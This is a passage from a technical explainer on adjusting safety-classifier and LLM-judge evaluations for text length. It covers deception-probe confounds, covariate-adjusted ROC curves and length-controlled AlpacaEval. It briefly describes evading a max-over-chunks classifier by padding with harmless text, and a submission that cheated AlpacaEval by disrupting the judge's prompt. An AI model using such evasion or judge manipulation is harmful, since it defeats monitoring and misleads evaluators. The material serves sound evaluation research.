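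Fitting on harmless texts alone has weaknesses too. If many harmful texts are longer than any harmless one, the evaluator has to extend the line beyond the data used to fit it. If the true relation is curved, a straight line won't remove all of the length effect. Even if the residuals average zero at every length, their spread may still vary with length, as it does when the score is a mean over chunks.

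#### Removing entropy from deception probes

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, used the same method on a different suspected confound, the model's uncertainty about its next token. Lying might increase that uncertainty, and a deception probe might detect only the increase. Kumar measured the uncertainty as the entropy of the token probabilities implied by the activations at the probe's layer, then removed the part of the activations that the entropy predicted. This corrects the probe's inputs rather than its final score.

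Across four Gemma 3 models and three datasets, removing entropy lowered AUROC by at most 0.0038, from 0.9990 to 0.9952. The lowest adjusted AUROC was 0.9705, for a probe that had scored 0.9688 before the adjustment. The paper's text gives the minimum as 0.985, which conflicts with its detailed results. The changes are so small that removing too much signal is not a concern, and entropy does not look like a major confound in these tests. However, a linear adjustment could miss a nonlinear relation between entropy and the activations.

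Kumar still suspects that the probes rely on style, such as hedging, a change of register or shorter responses. Telling the largest model to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a young child's, lowered the probe's average AUROC to 0.485. Depending on the model, 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers also contained the correct answer. On the two models where this was tested, the probe separated these answers from honest ones as easily as it did real lies, so it had probably learned to recognise the instruction to deceive.

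There is little evidence about response length in particular. A classifier trained on the words of the responses had an AUROC between 0.48 and 0.56, so there was little sign of an obvious difference in wording. But word-frequency classifiers often discard length, so a length-only baseline would be a better test of length.

A probe trained on four of the styles reached an AUROC of 0.983 on the other four in the largest model. Most of the recovery from 0.485 came from using a different layer, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921. The varied training added about 0.06, and Kumar accepts that the improved probe may still be recognising the prompt.

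### Comparing each harmful text with harmless texts of its own length

Medical researchers face a similar problem when the normal level of a marker rises with age. Holly Janes and Margaret Pepe (2009) developed a solution in *Adjusting for Covariate Effects on Classification Accuracy Using the Covariate-Adjusted Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*. The same method applies to a safety classifier, with length as the covariate instead of age.

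For each harmful text, the evaluator finds the share of harmless texts *of the same length* that score at least as high. Call this share *u*. A harmful text that outscores 97% of comparable harmless texts has a *u* of 0.03, whatever its raw score. The adjusted curve gives, for each false-positive rate *t*,

adjusted TPR(*t*) = share of harmful texts with *u* ≤ *t*

Ignoring ties, the area under the curve is 1 minus the average *u*. This area resembles a stratified AUROC, but it weights every harmful text equally, regardless of how many harmless texts share its length. Because the method uses ranks, it also works when the spread of scores changes with length, which a simple residual does not correct for.

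The curve also describes a rule that an operator can use. For a chosen false positive rate *t*, the operator sets a threshold *c*(*z*) for each length *z* so that a share *t* of harmless texts of that length score above it. The adjusted TPR is the share of harmful texts that score above the threshold for their length.

Suppose 80% of harmless texts are short. Scores average 0 for short harmless texts and 2 for long ones. Harmful texts score 1 higher on average than harmless texts of the same length, and scores within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The table compares two ways to reach an overall false-positive rate of 5%.

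| | One threshold for all texts | Threshold set by length |
|---|---|---|
| Short harmless texts flagged | 0.3% | 5% |
| Long harmless texts flagged | 24% | 5% |
| Short harmful texts caught | 4% | 26% |
| Long harmful texts caught | 61% | 26% |
| All harmful texts caught, if 80% are long | 50% | 26% |
| All harmful texts caught, if 20% are long | 16% | 26% |

When most harmful texts are long, the single threshold catches almost twice as many as the adjusted thresholds do, because it benefits from the link between length and harm. It catches fewer if attackers switch to short texts. Nearly all of its false alarms also fall on people who write long messages. An operator may have good reason to accept either rule, but the overall FPR of 5% does not show how they differ.

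Length-dependent thresholds also address the rising false-alarm rate of classifiers that take the highest score over many chunks. If chunks are independent, a false-positive rate of *t* for a text of *n* chunks requires a rate per chunk of

*q* = 1 − (1 − *t*)^(1/*n*)

Suppose harmless chunk scores are normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a false-positive rate *t* of 1%, the threshold is about 3.09 with 10 chunks, 3.72 with 100 and 4.26 with 1,000. If a harmful chunk has an average score of 4 and the same spread, the chance of catching it falls from about 82% to 61% and then 40%. Recall therefore falls with length even when the false-positive rate is held equal, and an attacker can raise the threshold by adding harmless text.

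Setting the thresholds requires only harmless texts, which live traffic supplies in large numbers. But a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate, estimated separately in each length bin, depends on the few highest scores in that bin. With 100 harmless texts in a bin, a single text largely determines the threshold. A regression that predicts the upper tail of the scores from length can share information between bins, but it requires an assumption about how the tail varies with length. Unlabelled traffic also contains some harmful messages. If one message in a thousand is harmful and most of these score highly, they will distort a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless messages.

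### Regression on a judge's verdicts

The best-known regression correction for length in language-model evaluation applies to the verdicts of an LLM judge. In AlpacaEval, the judge compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The win rate is the average preference for the tested model. Longer responses tended to win, so developers could raise a model's win rate by making it more verbose.

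Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences. In outline, the model is

log-odds of winning = model effect + *φ* × tanh(Δ/*s*) + instruction effect

Δ is the difference in length between the two responses, and *s* is the standard deviation of these differences. The tanh function flattens for large values, so a very long response gains little more than a long one. The instruction effect lets some models do relatively better on hard instructions. The evaluator calculates the adjusted win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all instructions.

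For example, suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons, its responses are all one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and *φ* is 1. The log-odds of winning are 0.41, and the length term is tanh(1), or 0.76. Subtracting that term leaves log-odds of −0.36, or a win rate of 41%.

Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by prompting GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the baseline, to be more concise or more detailed. Its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the adjusted rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across models, the win rates' rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with the correction. But people also tend to prefer longer answers, so agreement with their votes does not prove that the correction removed the right amount of the length effect.

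The regression cannot separate a judge's preference for longer answers from a real advantage that takes more words. If a model writes longer answers because it covers more of the question, setting the length term to zero may also remove some of the credit for that coverage. Fitting a residualising line on both classes has the same problem, but the judge regression has no harmless group on which to estimate the judge's bias alone. Independent human ratings could serve this purpose, and *Play Favorites* later included them in its regression.

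LMSYS, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, adopted a similar adjustment for human votes in August 2024. Its "style control" accounted for response length and the amount of formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text.

A length correction does not protect against attacks that work by other means. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) submitted the same text in response to every AlpacaEval instruction. They had designed the text to disrupt the judge's reading of its own prompt, and it got a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

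### Choosing a correction

In the table, "shared lengths" are lengths at which both classes occur. The entries for matching, stratifying and regression also apply to a difficulty confound, with difficulty in place of length.

| Method | Main assumption | Data lost | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length matching | Texts within a bin are comparable | Texts outside shared lengths, and the surplus class in each bin | How well would the unchanged scores rank texts if length were unrelated to harm? |
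| Stratified AUROC | Strata are narrow enough to remove the confound | Strata with only one class, and all pairs across strata | How well does the classifier rank texts of similar length? |
| Padding | Filler affects both classes equally and adds no new cue | None, but harmful content becomes diluted | Does the score still separate the classes when total length is equal? |
| Truncation | The remaining text still justifies its label | Everything after the cut, and texts that are too short | How well does the classifier work on excerpts of a fixed length? |
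| Residualising on harmless texts | The fitted relation holds for harmful texts and at their lengths | None, but it may require extrapolation | Do harmful texts score higher than their length predicts? |
| Covariate-adjusted ROC | There are enough harmless texts at each harmful text's length | Harmful texts with no harmless texts of similar length | How much harm does the classifier catch at an equal false-positive rate for every length? |
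| Regression on a judge's verdicts | The length term captures bias and not quality | None | Which response would the judge prefer if both were equally long? |
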